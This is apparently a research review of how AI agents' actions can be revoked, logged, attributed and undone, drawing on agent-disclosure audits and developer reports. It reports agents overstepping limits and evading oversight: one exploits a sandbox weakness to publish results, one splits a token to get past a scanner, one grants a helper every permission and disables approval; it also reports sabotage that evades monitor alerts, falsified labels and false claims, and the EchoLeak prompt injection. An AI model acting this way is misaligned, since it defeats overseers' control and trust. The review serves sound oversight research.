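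Ezell and colleagues apply their list to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe the attack, but not how the agent processed the email or what exactly Microsoft changed. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or had distinguished the two and followed the attacker's anyway.

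Missing records cannot explain all of that silence. Microsoft may not have kept every reasoning trace, but it must have known what its own patch changed. It may have had good reason to withhold this, because the details could help the next attacker. If so, the explanation from incentives applies, since disclosure would have been risky.

### Why withdrawn access lingers

A revoked token can keep working until it expires because a service may check the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. Zhu and Wang add that a service may have cached an earlier authorisation. Revoking the token also does not by itself stop credentials derived from it or jobs that a service has already accepted.

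Zhu and Wang's protocol requires services to block new actions under the old authority and to account for every job that passes between them. The second requirement is needed because asking each service whether it has finished can miss a job in transit. Suppose service A reports that it has nothing left to send, then sends a job to service B. If B reports that it has nothing waiting just before the job arrives, both reports are true, but the job is still on its way.

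The tests used simulated services. In three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the authority at its source, an action the agent had already scheduled still went through. When the receiving service also had a block in place, it refused the action. All 17 cases in a fuller set of tests came out as expected. The tests show whether a late action gets through, but they do not measure how many seconds a real deployer would have to wait until no late action could get through.

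Some systems make revocation easier by limiting what the agent holds. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys tokens that an agent can pass on only with equal or narrower permissions, and intermediaries that keep the credentials and make requests for the agent. An intermediary gives the deployer a single place to cut off access and record when it did so. But Zhou and Zhang also note that a delegated agent may carry on after its parent changes plan, and that a stored result may remain after permission to read the original ends.

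*VERA* (2026) sets out requirements for withdrawing a single link in a chain of delegation so that authorised work can continue. Any agent left with no permissions must still stop, even if it belongs to another organisation. A deployer that reports only how fast it can shut everything down would not reveal how much authorised work it interrupted.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) measured whether approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six open-source frameworks prevent further effects, and found that none fully did.

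Published measurements of revocation delay in working agent systems appear to be rare. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a log that would produce them by recording when the deployer revoked the agent's authority, when each counterparty learned of this, and each request that the counterparty then refused. Nobody seems to have tested the proposal, and it would need every counterparty to take part.

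A deployer could get a rougher figure itself by revoking a test agent's access and having the agent repeat a harmless request to each service every second until they all refuse. This would miss queued jobs and some derived credentials, but it would reveal a token that stays valid for an hour after revocation.

Zhu and Wang's rules do not allow complete proof if a required service offers no way to query it, block it or confirm that its work has ended. The overall result is then "indeterminate", even if all the other services offer these functions.

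### What can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring exactly what existed before an agent acted. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

A sent message fails the last condition. Even if the sender has a perfect backup and can delete the message from the recipient's inbox, a recipient who has read it still knows what it said. The sender can then only compensate for the message, however good the logging and permissions are.

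Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility labels for 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. They labelled 333 as read-only. Of the other 203, they considered only 31 exactly restorable and put 115 in the most severe class, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. The remaining 57 fell in between. These figures count available tools, so they don't show how often agents use the irreversible ones.

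The labels are also uncertain. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI assistance, agreed with the draft on 75 and chose a more severe class for 67 others. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had called exactly restorable, but he gave that label to only two tools. Part of the disagreement was about how to count side effects, such as a notification sent when an agent edits a record.

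*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by whether someone can undo them. It treats the resulting reversibility ratio for a task as known before the task begins, since it depends on the available tools. On that view, a company could report the ratio before running the agent. But if one reviewer can disagree with how a draft classifies half the tools, two honest companies could publish very different ratios for the same agent.

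Successful restoration can also erase later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, an agent edited a document and a colleague then made further changes. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's changes. Merging the versions preserved her changes if they were in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. A deployer that counts only files returned to their earlier state would rate restoring the saved copy as a complete success.

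*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a service completes an action but its confirmation gets lost. An agent that tries again may pay the same bill twice. The main study used 12 workflows and 5,760 runs, half of them with the fault. Without the fault, the agents completed 83.5% of the tasks. On tasks they could otherwise complete, the agents recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of cases. With simple retries, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect.

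Those agents used two small open models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models. However, Sah and colleagues found a similar gap with commercial models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. They tested recovery from a fault, so 46.7% is not the rate at which agents roll back a completed action when ordered to.

The differences between services are more informative than the average. A standard way to prevent duplicates is to attach a unique key to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. Three of the 12 workflows used services that supported such keys, and with keys attached the agents recovered every time without a duplicate. In three others, the database or the nature of the operation prevented duplicates anyway. In five of the remaining six, retrying produced a duplicate in every trial, whether or not the agent attached a key. Only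 the service could recognise the repeated request, so the agent's owner could take every precaution and still be charged twice.

Other researchers plan the reversal in advance. *POLAR* (2026) works out a recovery sequence that a person can inspect before approving an action. It also describes SagaLLM, which plans a compensating step for each step of a task and runs the compensating steps in reverse order if something fails. Such plans help only where a compensating step exists.

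*Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that database engineers already measure recovery time and recovery success, but that researchers studying agent memory have not adopted these measures. It also describes cases where restoring an agent to an earlier state repeats an action or revives a permission that should have lapsed. A company that rolls back an agent to correct a mistake could therefore also restore access it had revoked.

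### How much the design explanation still explains

Technical limits explain gaps in records much less than they first appear to. A company that deploys an agent today can log and sign its tool calls without a noticeable delay. If it later has no coverage figure, that is probably because nobody wanted to pay for the integration, handle the personal data or run the test. Technical limits are a better explanation for older systems and past incidents, where missing fields cannot be recovered. The evidence also comes from prototypes and open-source projects, so it cannot show how many companies already have good records and keep them private.

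Attribution, revocation and rollback face more serious technical obstacles, but many of these lie outside the deployer's system. A payment service could support unique keys, as some do, and a supplier could confirm when a revoked credential stopped working. The deployer cannot make either change itself, and the supplier has little reason to do so unless a customer or regulator asks. Divided responsibility is therefore often the cause of what the deployer sees as a limit of the technology.

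Some limits would remain even with willing suppliers, since a company cannot erase what a recipient has already read in an email. But it can count the emails its agent sent by mistake and report how many it corrected. It can also report, for example, that five of its seven suppliers confirmed a revocation within four minutes and that the other two could not confirm it at all. System design can explain why such figures are incomplete, but it is not a good reason to publish none.

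## Audits of what is published about agents

The prototypes show what a company could record about its agents, but not what real companies have in place. Outsiders can at least check what companies publish, and two groups of researchers have done this for agents. Staufer and colleagues compiled the AI Agent Index, which covers 30 products, and Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents. Both audits cover only what the researchers could find, so if they found nothing about a control, the company may have it but not have written about it, or the researchers may have missed the page.

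### How the researchers compiled the index

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 general-purpose products. Twelve are chat products with tools, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. Five operate a browser, phone or desktop, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other 13 are enterprise platforms where businesses build their own agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Each product also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a prominent or highly valued developer, so the results may not hold for small companies.

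The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in total, using information that was public on 31 December 2025. They read documentation, websites, papers and governance documents, and opened accounts where they could. They ran no experiments, so an entry about a stop button shows that the button exists but not what happens when a user presses it. A second researcher reviewed every entry, which led to discussion of only 37 fields. But checking an existing entry is easier than searching again, so the reviewer could easily have missed a page that the first researcher had also missed.

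The researchers distinguished "None found" from "None", which meant confirmed absence. The entry would be "None found" if a developer explained its emergency shutdown only in a manual for paying customers, and "None" if its public manual stated that there was no emergency shutdown.

They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave a lower figure of 198, which the final paper replaced. The paper's chart of the fields uses one colour for both "None" and "None found", so some of the 227 may be confirmed absences rather than missing information.

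Completed fields can also contain very little information. The average entry is 14 words long. Claude Code is the only product in the index with information in all eight safety fields, so the researchers print its full entry as an example. Under emergency stops, they recorded that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. Under usage monitoring, they recorded that the user can see how much context (the text the model is currently working with) is used. Both entries describe controls but include no accountability metric for them, so a customer could not learn from either how long a stop takes or whether anyone could later reconstruct what the agent did.

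### Stopping, recording and undoing

The index was not designed around revocation, audit trails, attribution and rollback, and its fields match them unevenly:

| Function | What the field covers | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control | How users can stop the agent or shut it down | 20 have a documented pause or stop; 4 run autonomously without one |
| Revocation | Only whether a user can withdraw an approval | No total published |
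| Audit trail | How users can see what the agent does | 10 show detailed action traces; 6 show only summarised reasoning |
| Audit trail | Activity tracking and usage statistics | 12 have none, or only notices about usage limits |
| Attribution | How the agent identifies itself to websites | 7 have stable published identifiers; 1 signs its requests |
| Attribution | Whether the agent tells people it is an AI | 21 have no documented default |
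| Rollback | No field | No result |

The four autonomous products without a documented way to stop an agent are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The last three are enterprise platforms, where an incoming email or a change in a database can start an agent with nobody watching. Agents that a business creates in Breeze need approval for their actions by default, but those that start automatically can work in the background without it.

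Some enterprise platforms can only halt all of a business's agents or withdraw the whole deployment, which makes stopping a single agent disruptive. If a retailer's refund agent shared such a platform with the agents that handle deliveries and returns, staff might wait for stronger evidence of a fault before interrupting all three.

The field on approvals covers a user withdrawing permission for an agent to edit files without asking, but not revoking the agent's credentials. A developer that has measured how long revocation takes has no field in which to report it.

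The ten products with detailed traces show the agent's actions and the reasoning text the model generates during a task. Users of the six that only summarise this reasoning may learn what the agent set out to do but not which tools it called. Neither total distinguishes information shown on screen during a task from information that remains available afterwards, which is the only kind that could serve as an audit trail. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor an individual run. These agents are the most likely to work unobserved, so their deployers depend most on a stored record.

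No field covers rollback, so the audit doesn't show whether any of the developers explains how to undo an agent's changes. The closest information is about approval before an action. Three coding agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. These approvals may prevent a mistaken payment, but they don't help users recover the money after one is made.

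### How an agent identifies itself to a website

When software requests a web page, it usually sends a short label that identifies it, called a user-agent string. The website also sees the IP address the request came from. The developers of seven agents publish stable labels and address ranges, which a website can compare with its own traffic. The label alone is weak evidence because anyone can copy it. Anthropic publishes labels for Claude's web activity but no fixed address ranges, so a website has no official list to check the address against.

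Six agents send websites browser identifiers like Chrome's and connect from home or local IP addresses, so their requests resemble a person's. If one of them fills in a form incorrectly, the website's log may show only an ordinary visitor.

ChatGPT Agent is the only product in the index that signs its requests. OpenAI adds a digital signature to each one, and the website checks it against a public key OpenAI has published. A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which OpenAI customer asked for the action. The website would still need OpenAI's help to trace the request to an account, as in the searches that Chocron and colleagues proposed.

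For browser agents, incentives are a more convincing explanation than system design for why so few developers sign requests, since a website that recognises an agent can block it. System design is a poor explanation because the signing method follows a published internet standard and OpenAI already uses it in a commercial product. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past systems designed to keep out bots. Perplexity publishes two labels, but Staufer and colleagues cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that undeclared crawlers used generic labels to avoid blocks. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

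Divided responsibility may matter more for enterprise platforms, which often reach the web through another company's search or scraping service. The platform may have little control over how these requests appear to the website. Sixteen of the 30 agents, many of them on enterprise platforms, have no clear public statement about how they access websites or whether they obey robots.txt, the file that site owners use to ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages.

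For 21 agents, the audit also found no documented default for telling users or third parties that they are dealing with an AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave this disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. If the business doesn't disclose it either, a shopper who is charged incorrectly may not know that an agent was involved.

### Missing safety information

The gaps are concentrated in the eight fields on safety and evaluation. Of the 240 entries in these fields, 135 are empty, or 56%, compared with about 8% of the rest of the index. The shares differ by type of agent:

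| Type of agent | Empty safety fields | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat | 42 of 96 | 44% |

These fields cover guardrails, sandboxing (running an agent in a closed-off environment), the risks a developer assessed, its safety tests, tests by outsiders, benchmark results, rewards for finding bugs, and known incidents. None covers revocation, audit trails, attribution or rollback. The 135 empty fields are evidence of how much developers publish about safety in general, but they don't measure how well developers can stop or trace an agent.

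The field on incidents also exaggerates the gap. It is empty for 22 agents, and in some cases there may have been no incident to report. Without that field, 111 of 210 entries are empty, or 53%, so the overall picture barely changes. (The counts for individual fields add up to 133, two fewer than the published total.)

Enterprise agents do worst partly because Staufer and colleagues did not normally give an agent credit for safety tests of its underlying model. This rule is sensible, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and permissions. But it means that a platform built on another company's model can have a blank entry for safety testing, even if that company has published hundreds of pages about the model.

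Enterprise developers publish more about compliance with general standards such as SOC 2, which covers how a service company protects its customers' data. HubSpot also names the firm that tested its Breeze product for security weaknesses, but gives no methods or results.

Developers publish more about what their agents can do than about their safety. Nine agents have published capability benchmarks, often without accompanying safety evaluations, and 25 have no published results from internal safety tests. Of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy, only four have any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. This pattern fits Milgrom's model, in which a salesman reports his most favourable data, but an outsider would see the same pattern if developers had never run the safety tests.

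The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about capabilities and little about safety. Comparing the two editions would not show whether disclosure has improved, because Staufer and colleagues changed the selection criteria and left only nine fields unchanged.

### Research papers and technical documents

Shi and DiFranzo did look for rollback, but mostly in a different kind of source. Of their 63 documents, 46 are research papers. The other 17 include six pieces of technical documentation, three engineering notes and three governance frameworks. They coded a function as "present" if a document gave explicit evidence of it and enough detail to recognise its role, and as "partial" if the document mentioned a mechanism but left its role vague:

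| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action and get a review | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

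Three rows add up to 62 because a function did not apply to one document.

Traces are clearly visible in 37 documents and recovery in only two, though some of the other 61 systems may still have a way to undo an action. In 38 cases, the document described something relevant, such as a saved copy of a code repository, but didn't give enough detail about what it could repair. Shi and DiFranzo did not count a simple retry as recovery, which is reasonable because a retry can repeat a payment instead of reversing it.

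The results depend heavily on where one primary coder drew the line between "present" and "partial", and Shi and DiFranzo report no estimate of how often a second coder would have agreed. If both categories counted, traces would be visible in 60 documents, checkpoints in 46, recovery in 40 and a way to challenge an action in 29. The order would be the same as when only "present" counts, but the gap between traces and recovery would shrink from 35 documents (37 against 2) to 20.

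The selection of documents also favours some functions over others. Shi and DiFranzo chose the 63 documents for their detail and included only those that described at least one mechanism between the model and the outside world. Tools are such a mechanism, which helps explain why they top the table. The sample is not random, so the percentages can't be applied to agents in general.

The large share of research papers is a more serious problem. Tau-bench, for example, describes simulated tasks in which an agent changes airline bookings and retail orders. The tasks affect no real passengers, so there was no reason to explain how to compensate them. If such a paper describes no complaints procedure, that is not evidence that an airline lacks one.

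Shi and DiFranzo therefore counted the 17 other documents separately. Traces were clearly present in nine, checkpoints in one and recovery in none. The pattern is the same, but 17 documents of several kinds are too few to show how companies usually document their agents. The only document with a clear way to challenge an action was a general design framework for AI, not a description of an agent.

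Despite these weaknesses, the audit supports the narrower conclusion that authors who describe an agent usually explain how it acts, and often how they can watch it, because they need both to build and debug it. They are often vague about how someone else could reverse or challenge an action, which they have less need to explain. Shi and DiFranzo found that 30 documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but almost none gave those people a procedure to follow.

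### Information that no audit requests

Each audit leaves out at least one of the four functions. The index has no field for rollback, and Shi and DiFranzo did not code revocation separately. Neither audit gives a total for how many developers explain how to withdraw an agent's credentials.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known audit of model developers, also has no indicator for withdrawing an agent's access, keeping an audit trail of its actions or undoing their effects. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 36 of which concern what happens after release. Several cover related matters, such as whether a company discloses misuse incidents or how long it keeps data.

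The average score was 40 out of 100, and companies were especially opaque about how people use their models and what effects that use has. This matters for agents because accountability metrics often divide by usage. If a developer reported that its agents had made 200 unauthorised purchases, readers could not judge the figure without knowing how many purchases the agents had made in total.

Official templates don't yet cover AI agents. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that a draft documentation standard from NIST covers only datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. A developer that followed the draft could complete every section without describing its agent's approval steps or permissions.

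Companies can disclose more when asked. For the 2024 edition of their index, Wan and colleagues' team asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, including how they enforce their usage policies. They evidently already had this information or could produce it within months.

Staufer and colleagues also contacted developers but got a much weaker response. On 12 December 2025, they sent each company a draft of its entries, explained what "None found" meant, and invited corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded at all, and they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A developer with a relevant public page could have filled a gap by sending a link.

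The low response is only weak evidence that most developers had no such page or didn't care about the gap. The request arrived shortly before the holidays and may not have reached anyone whose job was to answer it. Companies had a stronger reason to reply to the transparency index, because it published a score for each company and its team worked with many of them over several months.

### What absence from a document can show

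Most of the index records descriptions, and system design is a poor explanation when one is missing. A developer doesn't need a complete log to write whether its product has a stop button. If the page is missing, either the developer preferred not to write it or nobody was assigned to. System design is a serious explanation only for missing figures, such as the time it takes to revoke a credential, and neither audit systematically looked for those.

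Comparing products can help separate the other two explanations. Staufer and colleagues describe three products in detail. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. With Breeze, HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI supplies the models and a business configures the agent, so no company sees the whole system. Perplexity has direct access to the environment in which Comet runs.

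Incentives or low priority explain the gaps in Perplexity's disclosure about Comet better than divided responsibility does. If divided responsibility were the main cause, Perplexity should find it easier than HubSpot to report on its agent. But the researchers found no safety evaluation, outside testing or benchmark results for Comet, although Perplexity has published research on defending against malicious instructions in web pages. Divided responsibility remains a plausible explanation for HubSpot's Breeze. The researchers chose these products to illustrate three types of agent, so we can't tell from them which explanation is more common.

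Incentives explain IBM's case less well. Wan and colleagues gave it 95 out of 100, the highest score in their index's history, and concluded that differences between companies mainly reflect how much each one prioritises transparency. Yet IBM's watsonx is one of the four autonomous products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent. A company that publishes so much about its models is unlikely to be concealing a way to stop its agent. Perhaps the people who document IBM's models don't document its agents, or perhaps the researchers missed a page.

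Outsiders cannot settle such cases from documents, which don't show who inside a company had the information or when. Documents also don't show the probability that a company has measured nothing, which outsiders need in Dye's model. A developer that has published no revocation time may have measured it and disliked the result, or may never have measured it.

This evidence includes almost nothing about deployers. The index describes the platform that HubSpot sells, but a retailer that buys it then decides which credentials to give the agent, how long to keep its log, and who corrects a wrong refund. HubSpot's public documentation doesn't show how well its customers do these things.

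## What developers report about their own agents

Developers can produce figures that outside auditors can't, because they see some of how customers use their agents and also deploy agents themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both published many such figures in 2026. Most cover what agents tend to do, and few measure how well anyone can stop, record, trace or undo those actions.

### Anthropic's figures on agents in use

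Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The second comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and includes 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by users. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

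The API data cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic could analyse each tool call only in isolation. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product used overwhelmingly for programming. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying data, so Anthropic's model Claude classified it, and the researchers checked the results against internal data where they could.

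The Claude Code figures show how people supervise an agent as they get used to it:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so part of the first change may only reflect users finding the settings. Anthropic interprets the two changes together to mean that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

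The interruption rate is the closest the study comes to measuring stop controls, but it shows little about how well they work. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because users had enough help to continue alone. An interruption also counts the same whether it came before or after the agent deleted a file. To measure the stop control itself, Anthropic would have to report how long the agent kept acting after the interruption.

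Most turns give users little time to intervene, since the median lasts about 45 seconds. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. That cutoff had been less than 25 minutes a few months before, and it fell somewhat from mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast.

Anthropic also published figures on its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that staff had stopped paying attention. The higher success rate makes that less likely, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

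For the API sample, Anthropic estimates that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is probably too high. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

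### The 0.8% of actions that look irreversible

Anthropic found that 0.8% of the API tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Waghmare and Sufi had counted how many available tools have irreversible effects, and Anthropic's figure is an estimate of how often agents take such actions.

The figure for irreversible actions counts every tool call, including those that only read data, so it understates how often changes are irreversible. If, for illustration, one call in ten had changed something, 8% of the changes would have been irreversible. Nearly half of the calls also came from software engineering, where programmers can usually revert a change, and the sample gives extra weight to tasks with many small steps, such as repeated file edits. A retailer's refund agent might have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

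Claude also had to judge reversibility from the context of a single call. *Can You Undo It?* reports that one of its two authors reviewed draft labels for 148 tools and moved 67 of them to a more severe class, so a stricter definition could raise Anthropic's figure considerably. The remaining 99.2% also doesn't show that anyone had a saved copy or the authority to restore it. Anthropic's study estimates how many actions someone could in principle reverse, rather than a rollback rate.

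Anthropic often could not tell whether an action had happened. For example, it could not tell whether the trades that Claude ordered went through, and it believes that many apparent thefts of data were security tests. A customer might also have a person check the agent's output at a later stage that Anthropic can't see. Most importantly for audit trails, Anthropic cannot reliably connect a customer's separate API requests into one session, so the customer would have to reconstruct the run from its own log.

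### From approval to automatic blocking

The February approval figures were soon out of date for many users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, on most individual and team plans Claude Code now sends each tool call to a classifier instead of asking the user. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in, so that their administrators could review the change first.

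Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, points out that auto mode would still not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. He still prefers it to constant approval requests, because people asked to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention. A miss rate like this is more useful to a deployer than a statement that a classifier exists, but the 11% figure would apply to the deployer's own agents only if those agents made similar mistakes.

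The new default is in line with Anthropic's advice to policymakers. In its February study, the company opposed rules requiring a human to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The usage data support the claim that experienced users prefer to monitor and intervene, but they don't show that this is safer, because the study did not compare the damage done under monitoring with the damage done under approval of every action. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in avoiding approval steps, since they make its product slower to use.

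### OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using an experimental model that could work on its own for very long periods, they saw unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results publicly. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. Six later record entries cite it.

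The action was therefore quick to stop but impossible to reverse. The case doesn't meet Waghmare and Sufi's condition that no outsider has acted on the change. The leak did little harm, since it helped other contestants improve, but if confidential code had leaked, OpenAI would have had no better way to recall it.

In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and put them back together when the program ran. No single step looked like a violation, so a control that checked actions one at a time would have allowed them all.

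OpenAI responded by building a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, can pause the session and alerts the user, who decides whether the model may continue. To test it, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The post doesn't give the number of replays, catches or misses. It also omits the share of internal sessions monitored, the number of alerts and the time from an alert to a pause.

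At least one miss was more serious than "low severity" suggests. The model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, and only a timeout prevented this. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is limited evidence that none occurred, because the company would rely mostly on the same monitor to detect one.

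By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitoring covered all internal work in which the Astra model used tools, including training runs and evaluations, and alerted people who could stop it. The company had also paused any work that did not yet meet its new safeguards. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. The two weeks refers to how long the training stayed paused, but a customer worried about a runaway agent would need to know how long it takes to stop one.

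Coverage for customers is less complete than a short summary suggests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company has added monitoring to all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment. The full card contains several qualifications:

- The monitor does not cover Astra in Chat Completions, one of the interfaces through which customers can use the model.
- Some requests through another interface carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect the requests into one run or pause it.
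- The monitor works alongside the agent instead of checking each action in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

Pausing a conversation is also only a stop control, so queued jobs and working credentials may outlast it.

In sabotage tests, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Sol model sometimes avoided triggering the monitor's highest alert level, which summons the security team. A more specialised monitor that could see the model's full reasoning and actions caught nearly all of the sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has an appendix on monitoring internal use, which covers automated checks on actions already taken and controls that block actions before they happen.

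### What the system cards measure

System cards contain many more numbers, most of them from tests of whether a model misbehaves. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action in a workplace task | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction in a workplace task | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | 7.4% | 4.3% |
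| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Kept looking for a way past a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict how often an agent fails in ordinary use. In the second and third rows, telling the older model when to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. Any customer could try a similar rule.

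The figures also change with the version of the test. For the planted target, the card gives 55.4% for the older model, and a later appendix with an updated test gives 59.6%. OpenAI's launch page gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. Anyone who compared one model's score from the launch page with another's from the appendix could mistake a change in the test for a change in behaviour.

A score of zero means little on its own, as an outside test in the same card shows. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after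 only automated replies. A complete log with an "approval received" field could therefore still be wrong about whether a person had approved anything.

An agent's own account of its work can't replace the log either. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task and sometimes repeated the false claims when questioned. The older model falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs.

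### A simulation on real internal tasks

OpenAI came closer to the rate a deployer would see by testing Astra on 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to agents. It had Astra redo the last turn of each conversation, with another model simulating most of the tools' responses. The monitor flagged 34 serious violations, or about one in 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for the older model. Serious violations include deleting stored data without approval and disabling a monitoring system. If its tasks resembled OpenAI's, a company running 10,000 a day could expect about six serious flags daily.

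The number of serious flags depends on what the monitor can recognise and on how Astra behaves when it suspects it is being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had mentioned a possible test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

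Two of the flagged cases would have been awkward to investigate. In the first, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service, so Slack's records would presumably have attributed the access to the service rather than to Astra. In the second, a user asked for a helper that would run every hour to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected systems and switched off approval for individual actions. Someone who then withdrew Astra's access might not have known that the helper existed.

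OpenAI also tested *dots*, its always-on agents, by changing their task or permissions halfway through. The agents responded correctly in 45 of 49 trials, including all 17 in which their permissions explicitly changed. This is the closest of OpenAI's tests to revocation, but it measures whether an agent obeys when permission is withdrawn, and deployers need revocation most when an agent does not obey. The sample is also small enough that an agent with a 10% failure rate would pass all 17 permission trials about one time in six.

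Over longer periods, dots more often lost track of what they were allowed to do. With five other tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of samples contained a moderate violation of scope, such as carrying information from one task to an unrelated one. With ten, the share rose to 19.7%. OpenAI saw no severe violations in these tests.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that a later card adds a test of whether a model will publish harmful content to public package registries, which distribute code for other people's software.

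### What customers have to do themselves

Both developers give business customers tools for supervising agents and leave much of the work to them. OpenAI lets enterprise customers receive automatic alerts about possible misbehaviour, which their own security teams can investigate. If OpenAI has agreed not to store a customer's data, a detailed explanation of why the monitor stopped the agent may not be available. The customer would then depend on its own log for an audit trail.

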